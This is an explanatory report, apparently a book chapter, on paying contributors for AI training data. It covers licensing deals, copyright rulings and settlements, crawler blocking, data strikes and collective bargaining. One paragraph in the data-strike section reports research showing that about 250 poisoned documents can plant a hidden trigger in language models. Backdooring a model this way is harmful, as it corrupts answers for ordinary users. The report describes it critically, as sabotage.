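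In December 2024 and January 2025, former workers sued the annotation platform Scale AI in California, claiming that it had underpaid them by treating them as independent contractors. California employers owe employees a minimum wage and overtime, whereas a contractor paid by the task receives nothing extra when instructions take an hour to read or a reviewer rejects the work.

Large sums have gone to the owners of data-annotation companies. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, more than 20 times the disclosed value of all the deals that Jia and colleagues collected. The payment was for shares in the company, so it does not measure what annotators earned.

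### How secrecy distorts the totals

Public lists miss most deals. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. With 91 public deals, that would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private ones. The private deals must be much smaller, because at the average of $24 million a year that Kelly once calculated, they would cost $109 billion to $218 billion a year, several times OpenAI's total spending in 2025. At $100,000 each, they would add $455 million to $910 million, which could still double the known total.

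Secrecy makes the total look too small and the average deal look too large. Listed companies have to report big contracts, and journalists look for them, so the deals with known prices tend to be the biggest. In Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, Kelly multiplied the average price of 16 deals by all 34 on his list to get $817 million for 2024. He acknowledged that the average was probably too high and the number of deals too low. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

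One contract, with News Corp, also raises the average. The 15 deals whose prices make up the $677.3 million have a mean of $45 million and a median of $25 million. Without the News Corp deal, the mean falls to about $31 million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours large, English-language and American agreements, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers pay or what publishers elsewhere receive.

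The nine sellers with known prices in the table together receive about $460–500 million a year, if Reddit's $203 million covers two to three years and Wiley's two payments cover one year each. This total combines figures from 2024 with contracts signed in 2026, and counts News Corp's deal with Meta at its maximum value. Adding Mercor's revenue brings it to nearly $1 billion. Including private licences and other annotation companies could make the total much higher, so the earlier guess that contributors gained up to $3 billion in 2025 remains plausible. Much of that money would go to aggregators and platforms.

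Six of the 73 recorded deals share revenue with creators. This probably overstates how common such terms are, because a company has more reason to announce that it pays its authors or musicians than that it keeps the money.

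## What court rulings and settlements have changed

A developer that can legally copy an article for free has no reason to pay for permission. The article's owner can then sell only what the copy lacks, such as access to paywalled pages, new material or a convenient, clean feed. If unlicensed copying is illegal, the owner can also sell the right to copy, at a price that depends on what a court would do to a developer that copied without permission.

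In the earlier example, the owners of two interchangeable archives bargain jointly with a lab that earns 80 with the archives and 40 without them. Suppose the lab copies the archives without a deal, spends 2 on lawyers and has a chance q of losing in court and owing 16 in damages. The owners can expect 16q from suing. A deal would save the legal fees, and the two sides would split that saving equally, so the price is 16q + 1. It is 5 when q is ¼ and 9 when q is ½. If the owners had no case, the price would be 0. If a court would order the lab to stop using the archives, the lab would earn 40 again, and the price would be 20.

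### Fair use and the flood of machine-made works

In the United States, q depends mostly on fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
2. the nature of the original, since a novel gets more protection than a factual report
3. how much of the original the defendant copied
4. the effect on the market for the original

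The first and fourth fair use factors mattered most in deciding the main AI cases, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair use and artificial intelligence* (2026).

The hardest arguments concern the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the original work. A model trained on romance novels can write thousands of new ones without copying any particular book, and together these could take readers away from human novelists. Lawyers call this market dilution. Two federal judges in California disagreed about it in the same week of June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought it could be the strongest argument against developers, because copyright exists to give people a reason to write. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. The U.S. Copyright Office had accepted the theory in a report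 a month earlier.

Market dilution is easier for a large group of authors to prove than for a single author. A model trained without one novelist's books would produce nearly as many competing novels, so she would struggle to show that copying her work caused the harm. Her books also add very little to the model's quality.

Judges also disagree about whether the loss of licence fees for training counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count it. They considered the argument circular, since the owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. But Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, considered the effect on a potential market for AI training data. Under his approach, every licence a publisher signs makes it easier to prove that such a market exists.

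### Rulings on training

| Case | Decided | What the developer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California | June 2025 | Trained on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Training was fair use, the pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California | June 2025 | Trained Llama on books by 13 authors | Fair use |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich | November 2025 | Reproduced song lyrics | Infringement, under appeal |
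| *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich | July 2026 | Trained a music generator on songs from YouTube | Infringement |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, federal appeals court | September 2026 | Trained a legal search engine on a rival's summaries | Not fair use |

Alsup judged the training separately from the way Anthropic obtained the books, a distinction that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) put in its headline. He also approved of Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Under this ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a book instead of licensing it. If the copy is second-hand, the author earns nothing from the sale.

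Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors who sued had brought no evidence of market harm. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so they had to win decisively on that point, according to *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. In a table of American decisions, Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering (Contreras (2026)). The ruling covers only the 13 authors who sued, so others can still sue Meta and present sales figures as evidence.

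The *ROSS* decision is the first by an American appeals court on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. ROSS, a start-up, hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, and the contractor based many of the questions on headnotes. The trial judge found the questions so close to 2,243 headnotes that no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

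The appeals judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* stressed competition. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS aspired to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the Third Circuit's fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The decision is a poor guide to chatbot cases because ROSS's program wrote nothing and only returned passages from judgments. It also binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US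 Virgin Islands, while the main chatbot cases are in New York and California.

Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude could be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

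### Memorised songs in Munich

GEMA, a German collecting society for music, has won twice in a Munich court by showing that AI models could reproduce its members' work. In November 2025 the court ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). In July 2026 it ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs.

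The Munich judges in the Suno case compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. The Munich judges also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it was not fair use. They said *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were different because the models in those cases had not reproduced the works for users, whereas simple prompts got Suno's software to produce songs very close to the originals (JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*).

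Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the decision against Suno as the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can breach German copyright. The court ordered Suno to stop training on six songs and to stop offering in Germany a model that contains them. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports a penalty of €250,000 per breach.

The archive example suggests that a court order to stop is usually worth more to an owner than damages, because the developer may have to give up a national market. A developer can easily remove six songs, but GEMA could use the same argument for any song that a model can reproduce. Models mostly memorise works that appear many times in their training data, so this argument helps the owners of well-known songs. A composer whose work the model learned from but cannot reproduce has a much weaker claim.

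### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The payment was for downloading pirated copies, since Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. Buying one copy of each of the 482,000 books at $20 each would have cost less than $10 million, so the settlement is a poor measure of what the books were worth as training data.

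The company could have owed much more if it had lost at trial. Without proving any loss, owners of registered works can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work under American law, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that is between about $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, about four times the minimum.

Alsup had also let the owners sue as a class, so one team of lawyers bargained for all of them, including novelists with one book who could hardly have afforded to sue alone. The settlement is more than twice the $677.3 million that Jia and colleagues counted in disclosed data deals, but it equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

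Authors do not receive the whole $3,000. Lawyers' fees come out of the fund first, and the judge rejected complaints that the fees were too high (TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026)). For trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, which claimants can change to match their contract. If fees and costs took 15 per cent, each side would get about $1,300 per book. Authors whose publisher had returned the rights could keep the full amount left after fees and costs. Owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by July, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

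Authors who accepted HarperCollins's earlier licence with Microsoft received $2,500 a title, more than authors received for books that Anthropic took from pirate sites. However, the licence covered only selected titles.

Many copyright owners got nothing from the settlement. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books, including duplicates, but the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Publishers routinely register major American titles, but foreign and self-published authors often do not. Bloggers and forum users almost never register their writing, so a similar settlement over web pages would leave most of them out.

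The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It did not license future training or settle claims over Claude's output. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training, which remains a single trial judge's opinion.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The case is now one of several before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in which publishers say the companies copied 10.8 million works. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. He had not ruled on fair use by early December.

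The Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling Judge Stein that training is fair use and a matter of national security (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). Stein does not have to follow this advice. Constantin contrasts the department's position with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which expects developers that sell models in Europe to respect EU copyright rules wherever they train them.

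Economists are divided too. Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the publishers, while Gans, whose model favours judging each use afterwards, is one of the 20 supporters OpenAI quoted on its website. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation, whose brief argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, publishers could charge for the use of their pages in answers but not for training on their archives.

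OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million, and the company says the news publishers' own experts found similarly low rates (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). At that rate, a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,200 copies daily, too few to replace a newspaper.

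The publishers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding its tools for searching them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the missing logs differed from the rest, the sample could be misleading. More importantly, the count leaves out summaries, which can satisfy a reader without repeating a sentence of the original.

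Documents unsealed in September 2026 suggest that some employees expected AI products to substitute for publishers' work. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive". Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history" (Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Executives described the money at stake in selling AI models as "gazillions", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*.

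The publishers' lawyers chose these quotations, and none includes an estimate of what news is worth. Turley ran the product, so his remark is useful evidence of market harm. It is weaker evidence about training, since OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can discuss current news only because of its separate browsing feature. Hecht has co-written papers with Vincent on how the public could use its data as leverage over technology companies, so his view may not be typical of Microsoft.

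The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, under which copying for a similar purpose needs a good justification. They argue that the companies had no such justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to learn general skills (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). This argument could help the publishers win the case, but it would hurt them in a price negotiation, where they want their articles to look essential. The court record is therefore an unreliable guide to what either side thinks the data is worth.

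The publishers also want damages for each article. Damages on 10.8 million articles would total $8.1 billion at the $750 minimum, or $32 billion at the $3,000 rate from the Anthropic settlement. The higher figure is nearly as much as OpenAI spent in 2025. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles and says damages should not be calculated per article.

A ruling on 4 December 2026 may help publishers that never registered their copyrights. A federal appeals court in New York revived a lawsuit in which Raw Story, a news site, accuses OpenAI of removing authors' names and other copyright information from thousands of articles. According to Raw Story (2026), the judges held that the site had plausibly shown its right to sue and should be allowed to amend its complaint. They did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. This kind of claim does not require registration,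 and damages start at $2,500 per violation, so a successful claim over 1,000 articles could bring at least $2.5 million.

### Deals before and after the rulings

OpenAI's 2024 contract with News Corp is worth about $50 million a year. Two years later, after Chhabria had ruled in Meta's favour, Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to the same amount. If Meta were paying mainly for permission to train, its victory should have lowered the price. It may be paying for current articles, or protecting itself against future lawsuits, since Chhabria warned that better-prepared plaintiffs could win. It may also value news more than OpenAI did.

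Kelly's figures show that the shift from training deals towards live access had begun by 2024, before either California ruling. The shift also fits the rulings, since a developer that can train for free would pay only for what it cannot copy.

Prices can also move before a ruling or stay the same after one. In the archive example, if both sides already estimate q at ¼ and a judgment leaves it there, the price stays at 5, even though the opposite judgment would have changed it. Settlements and licences can in turn affect rulings. Developers settle to avoid a ruling, as Anthropic did before its trial, and under Bibas's approach new licences can influence how a judge assesses market harm.

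A better test of the law's effect on prices would compare a contract with its renewal between the same buyer and seller. Axel Springer's three-year contract with OpenAI dates from December 2023, so its renewal terms would show whether the annual price has changed. But OpenAI's revenue has grown enormously and it already has the old articles, which would also affect the new price.

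## What happens when contributors withhold or stop producing data

Contributors with weak legal claims can still stop publishing, or block developers' access to what they publish. Either should leave a developer worse off without a deal and so raise the price of data. The best evidence on whether contributors do stop publishing comes from art and photography websites that suddenly changed their AI policies.

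### Image sites that opened up to AI

In the summer of 2020, the free photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its images as a dataset for AI. Peukert and four colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, followed the photographers whose pictures were included. In November 2022, the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator and put every member's work into the training data by default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied how artists responded. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, examined a large stock image library that announced in December 2022 that it would sell AI-made pictures.

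All three studies compare the people or markets most exposed to the change with less exposed ones, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out.

| Study | Most exposed | Comparison group | Difference after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* | Photographers with images in the Unsplash dataset | 3,754 photographers with eligible images that Unsplash did not release | About 37% fewer uploads a month |
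| Lin | 4,388 digital artists on DeviantArt who do not use AI | 559 makers of crafts, such as jewellery and dolls, on the same site | 21% fewer works |
| Goldberg and Lam | 1,445 search terms open to AI images | 395 brand names, for which the library bars AI images | 20% fewer images made without AI |

In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose find that creators became less active on the Chinese site Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese site, after it banned AI art. A general loss of interest among Chinese illustrators could not explain both changes.

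The four studies agree less closely than Peukert suggests in describing their effects as strikingly similar, at about a fifth. Lin's estimate falls to 12 per cent with a different statistical method, and is then indistinguishable from zero. An early version of the Lofter study put the fall there at 40 to 50 per cent, according to Lin. The Unsplash estimate of 37 per cent shrinks when the calculation uses logarithms, probably because a few very prolific photographers then count for less. The choice of calculation matters because the free exception in Peukert's model would lose 37 per cent of total surplus, rather than 21, if new works fell by the larger figure.

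Artists who upload less to one site may still produce as much work. Lin also looked at 1,467 digital artists and craft makers who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. Compared with the craft makers, the digital artists cut their output on DeviantArt by about 24 per cent, but their Instagram output did not change significantly. They apparently kept making art but stopped posting all of it on DeviantArt. This hurts DeviantArt more than it hurts AI developers as a group, since Meta owns Instagram and trains its models on public posts there.

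### Why people stopped

None of these studies can identify why people stopped contributing, as Peukert acknowledges, and the reason determines what would bring them back. A royalty might satisfy photographers who resent unpaid use. It would do less for an illustrator whose customers now prefer cheap AI pictures, because those pictures would still be on sale. People who object to the lack of consent may want a way to refuse, however much they are offered.

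Unsplash provides the best evidence that using people's work to train AI in itself discourages them from contributing. Its dataset came out two years before image generators became widely available, and its photographers give their pictures away, so they had no sales on the site to lose. But their reaction could reflect either anger at not being asked or fear of future competition. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, which fits fear of competition slightly better.

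The DeviantArt comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of training than it seems. Craft makers' photographs went into the training data too, so the gap between the groups measures the effect of being easy to imitate. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had also become available in the preceding four months. DeviantArt changed its default to exclude members' work after only two days, yet Lin finds that digital artists published less through the end of 2023. Either the change did not restore their trust, or the default was not the main problem.

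Goldberg and Lam studied the arrival of competing products, not training. They still found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 14 per cent in the six months between the library's announcement and the start of the policy, so photographers seem to have acted on what they expected. After the policy started, sales of images made without AI fell by about 32 per cent, while the total number of new images more than doubled. Production fell by about 17 per cent for search terms that mainly return pictures of people, compared with 23 per cent for others. The library requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, which may protect photographers who hire models.

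Kim and Jin found more direct signs of competition on Pixiv, a Japanese art site. After AI image generators arrived, illustrations attracted fewer bookmarks, and illustrators who drew characters from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Lin found no evidence on DeviantArt that AI art drew attention away from artists who did not use AI, so the reason artists post less may differ between sites. On Lofter, creators posted about being replaced, the poor quality of AI work and copyright infringement.

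It is uncertain whether payment would bring back the missing work. Peukert cites a study of Italian opera, which found that composers wrote more and better operas after Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy. But extending copyright on existing works has mostly raised prices without encouraging new ones. Both findings support paying for future work rather than old archives, although neither concerns people who post for pleasure.

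### Questions that moved to chatbots

Programmers stopped using the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow because they got answers faster from ChatGPT, not because they objected to it. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's activity fell by about 25 per cent relative to the others. The decline has continued, and by the end of 2025 users were asking a few thousand questions a month, compared with around 200,000 at the site's peak.

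When programmers ask ChatGPT a question they would once have posted publicly, OpenAI can learn from the conversation if their settings allow it, including whether the suggested code worked. Its rivals and the public do not see the exchange. The fall in public data therefore does not weaken every AI developer equally, and could strengthen the one with the most users. Everyone loses the answer that an experienced programmer would have written and others would have corrected.

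After Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, several members protested by deleting or defacing their old answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Members had published under a licence they could not revoke, and many collections already contained copies of their answers.

### Blocking crawlers

Website owners can refuse more effectively than individual members can. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training collections. Within a year, sites holding about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection, had barred AI crawlers completely in their robots.txt files. Among the largest and most actively maintained sources, the share was 28 per cent. Sites' terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, though crawlers do not normally read those terms.

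In January 2025, such rules excluded 8 per cent of the text in the collection that Fan and colleagues filtered for their experiment. News sites block crawlers far more often. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that around the end of 2025, 79 per cent of 100 leading British and American news sites barred at least one training crawler, and 71 per cent barred at least one crawler that fetches pages for answers. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has also blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, so many small site owners now refuse them without having to learn how.

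Photographers have been taking pictures off their websites. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, which found 46 per cent fewer images on members' websites than a year before. But the averages the article quotes, 14,000 images per member in 2025 and 9,000 in 2026, imply a fall of 36 per cent. The association attributes the change to fear of scraping, though members who answer a survey about AI may be more worried about it than other members.

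Compliance with a robots.txt file is voluntary. TollBit, which sells protection against bots that ignore the file, estimated that the share of AI bots' visits that did so rose from 3.3 per cent in late 2024 to about 13 per cent a few months later. Companies also disagree about what counts as crawling. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages because users had asked for them, which it does not consider crawling. Cloudflare blocks bots at the network level, so a bot has to evade detection rather than just ignore a file.

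A site that blocks crawlers can also lose readers. Google lets site owners opt out of having their pages used to train its Gemini models, but that setting did not cover the AI summaries in search results, which relied on the ordinary search crawler. A publisher that blocked the search crawler would disappear from Google's search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of the summaries separately.

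Earlier disputes over news aggregators suggest that publishers can lose traffic when they withhold content. Peukert cites studies in which visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8 to 14 per cent after Google News closed in Spain. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimates that large publishers that blocked AI bots lost 23 per cent of their total traffic and 14 per cent of their human visitors. Publishers choose whether to block, so some of that loss may have other causes. If the estimate is roughly right, a publisher that depends on advertising could lose more revenue by blocking AI bots than it would earn from a licence.

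### How many people a data strike needs

Data leverage is the power that people have over a company because it depends on their data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways of using it. People can withhold data (a data strike), corrupt it (data poisoning) or give it to a competitor (conscious data contribution). *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, both by random groups of users and by groups that shared something, such as a favourite genre. Strikes by groups with something in common can do particular damage to recommendations for similar people who stay.

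The number of contributors who must withdraw to reduce a product's value depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data falls. On the diminishing-returns curve from the bargaining section, 15 per cent of equally productive contributors must withdraw to reduce the value by 1 per cent, 57 per cent to reduce it by 5 per cent, and 83 per cent to reduce it by 10 per cent.

Strikes are far more practical when a few people supply most of the data. Suppose that a tenth of a forum's members write nine tenths of its posts. The forum's data loses about 0.6 per cent of its value if a random tenth of the members leave, but about 13 per cent if the most active tenth leave. Strikes are also more practical in narrow subjects. If only 1,000 specialists write about a rare disease and the same curve applies to that subject, about 575 of them could make a model 5 per cent worse at it by striking, although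 the effect on the whole model would be too small to notice.

A few companies can hold the rights to works made by many people. Peukert notes that existing tools for opting out of AI training cover huge numbers of works, but that a small group of rights holders, such as stock photography sites, accounts for most of the tools' use. Such a site could withdraw millions of pictures with one decision, whereas the photographers would have to find one another and persuade each other to act together.

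Even a well-supported data strike can fail if developers can get substitutes for the withheld data. Fan and colleagues found that other sites copy *New York Times* articles, so a strike that withheld general news would have to include everyone who republishes it.

Contributors need far fewer people to have an effect by giving data to a competitor than by withholding it. In simulations by Vincent and Hecht (2021), a fifth of users could sometimes bring a small rival 80 per cent of the way to the larger company's best performance. On the curve above, losing a fifth of its data would reduce the value of the incumbent's product by about 1.3 per cent, but a newcomer with only that fifth would have a product worth about 91 per cent as much. This assumes that the newcomer can pay for computing and attract customers, which is a large assumption for language models. The added competition would mainly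 benefit users, through lower prices, and contributors would gain only if the rival agreed to pay them.

Poisoning also needs few participants. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden flaw in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The flaw made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase but did not affect its other answers. Planting such a flaw is closer to sabotage than to bargaining, because contributors cannot offer to remove it from a trained model and the flaw would harm ordinary users.

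### Old data and new data

Contributors who withdraw their data gain almost no power over existing models, because developers keep the copies they have already made. C4 dates from a 2019 crawl, and anyone can still download it, including pages whose owners have since barred AI crawlers. With the seven-year half-life mentioned earlier, a developer's existing text would still have half its value after seven years, even if everyone stopped writing now. Few contributors could strike for that long, and synthetic data might keep the old text useful for longer.

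Contributors have more leverage when they withhold fresh data, because developers need it immediately. A publisher with exclusive reporting, or a site where people review local plumbers, can withhold data that a developer can't easily replace, and a chatbot's users may notice the gap and switch to a competitor. Blocking crawlers that fetch pages for answers is therefore a stronger threat than blocking crawlers that collect training text, if the blocks work.

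### Whether withdrawal has changed anyone's terms

Artists have won policy changes from DeviantArt and Lofter, but not payment. DeviantArt reversed its default within two days of the protests, before anyone could have measured a fall in uploads. Lofter removed its image generator, but Lin notes that artists' output there did not recover. Both companies depend on artists to attract visitors, which gave the protesters leverage that they lack with OpenAI or Google.

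People Inc. has made the clearest claim that blocking led to payment. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said in September 2025 that blocking AI crawlers through Cloudflare had led AI companies to negotiate. Agreements with Microsoft and Meta followed within months. Vogel had an obvious reason to present the tactic as a success, and publishers that did not block also signed deals in that period. People Inc. did not block Google's crawler, because search still supplied about a quarter of its traffic, and Vogel complained that Google used the same crawler for search and AI.

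Reddit also restricted access before it was paid. In 2023 it announced charges for bulk access to its posts, partly because AI companies were collecting them for free, and in early 2024 it signed a contract with Google. Reddit might have got a deal without restricting access, since its posts were useful and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The users who wrote the posts had no part in setting the price.

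## Collective bargaining proposals and the attempts so far

Scholars have proposed several kinds of organisation that could negotiate for people such as Reddit's users. Publishers, unions and governments have tried some of them. The largest AI developers have mostly preferred to sign deals with one seller at a time.

### Four proposals

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue that people who supply data to online companies are doing unpaid work and should organise as workers do. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues call the big platforms monopsonists, buyers dominant enough to hold down the price, and suggest a "data labor movement" as one way to push back. A strike by such a movement would deprive a platform of both data and audience, because the same people provide both.

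Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier were among that paper's five authors. In an article for Brookings, Lanier and Weyl wrote that paid data work might provide income and a sense of purpose if machines replaced many jobs. They then proposed in Harvard Business Review's *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* that competing intermediaries should negotiate royalties or wages for their members. In Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an imagined history of such a system, members vote on decisions and move to another coalition if they disagree.

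RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started, has tried this on a small scale. Its *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes a legal framework for managing a collection of recordings by British choirs, and a planned tool that would let news organisations control who trains on their data. The foundation recommends that groups create unique, non-public datasets, which avoids selling data that developers have already copied.

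Vincent, Prewitt and Li make the broadest proposal. They want journalists, researchers, artists, unions, online communities and religious groups to pool their information and negotiate through trusted representatives. Besides seeking payment, the representatives could limit what developers do with a model or require them to report how they use the data.

Jia and colleagues propose an exchange instead of a permanent organisation. Software would run small experiments on samples to estimate which combination of datasets would most improve a model at a particular task. The owners of those datasets would form a temporary union, and developers would bid for the bundle or pay according to the predicted improvement.

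| Proposal | Who joins | What they negotiate | How members share the money | What keeps members in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour | Users of online services | Pay for everyday data | By what each person's data adds | Solidarity |
| Competing intermediaries | Anyone, through an organisation they choose | Royalties or wages, and conditions of use | By each organisation's rules | Benefits of membership |
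| Collective bargaining for information | Professions, unions and communities | Payment, limits on use and reporting | Left open | Left open |
| Data exchange | Owners of datasets that suit one task | A price for the bundle, or a share of revenue | By a rule like the Shapley value | The union lasts for one task |

None of these proposals deals well with members who accept better private offers. Vincent and colleagues urge members to close off ways for developers to get the same information without negotiating, but that restrains developers more than members.

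Another problem with the exchange is that software matching datasets that work well together will tend to group complements, whose owners earn less by bargaining jointly. Owners of interchangeable data would compete to get into the bundle. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these owners could keep undercutting one another on price, and suggest that unions set minimum standards for their members' data. They have not built or tested the exchange.

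### Competition law

Sellers who agree on a common price usually break competition law. In the United States, price fixing between competitors can be a crime, and a reasonable price is no defense. American law makes an exception for employees, who can form a union and bargain over wages. Novelists, freelance illustrators and newspaper companies are independent businesses, so the exception doesn't normally cover them.

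Songwriters found a way to sell jointly without this exception. In the United States, the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI each sell a blanket licence, which covers every song in the society's collection for one fee. The broadcaster CBS challenged this as price fixing, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that it was not automatically illegal. The judges noted that a licence for millions of songs was a different product from a licence for one song, and that composers could still make their own deals with broadcasters.

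The second condition protects buyers but weakens the sellers' bargaining position. In the two-archive example, the owners get a total of 20 if they can bargain only as a group, and 10 if they bargain separately. If they form a society but remain free to sell alone, a lab that rejects the society's price can sign with each owner separately for a total of 10, so it has no reason to pay the society more. The society can get the owners more only by making the deal cheaper to arrange. If separate contracts would cost the lab an extra 4 in legal work, splitting that saving equally brings the owners' total to 12.

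Vincent and colleagues consider the legal risk perhaps the most basic obstacle to collective bargaining. They want the two American competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, to declare joint ventures of this kind lawful. They also point to the doctrine of Parker immunity, under which a state government can replace competition with an arrangement it supervises. In a footnote, they accept that organised sellers could become an unhealthy cartel too.

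The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have temporarily exempted news publishers from antitrust law so they could bargain collectively with platforms. If talks failed, an arbitrator could have chosen between the two sides' final offers. Congress has considered versions of the bill since 2018 without passing one. One estimate tied to the bill put the amount platforms owed American publishers at over $11 billion a year.

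European law gives individuals somewhat more freedom to bargain collectively. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2022 let self-employed people without staff, but not publishing companies, bargain collectively with a client that has at least ten employees or a turnover above €2 million. Freelance illustrators may therefore be freer to bargain collectively with a publisher in Paris than with one in New York.

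### The Internet Licensing Collective

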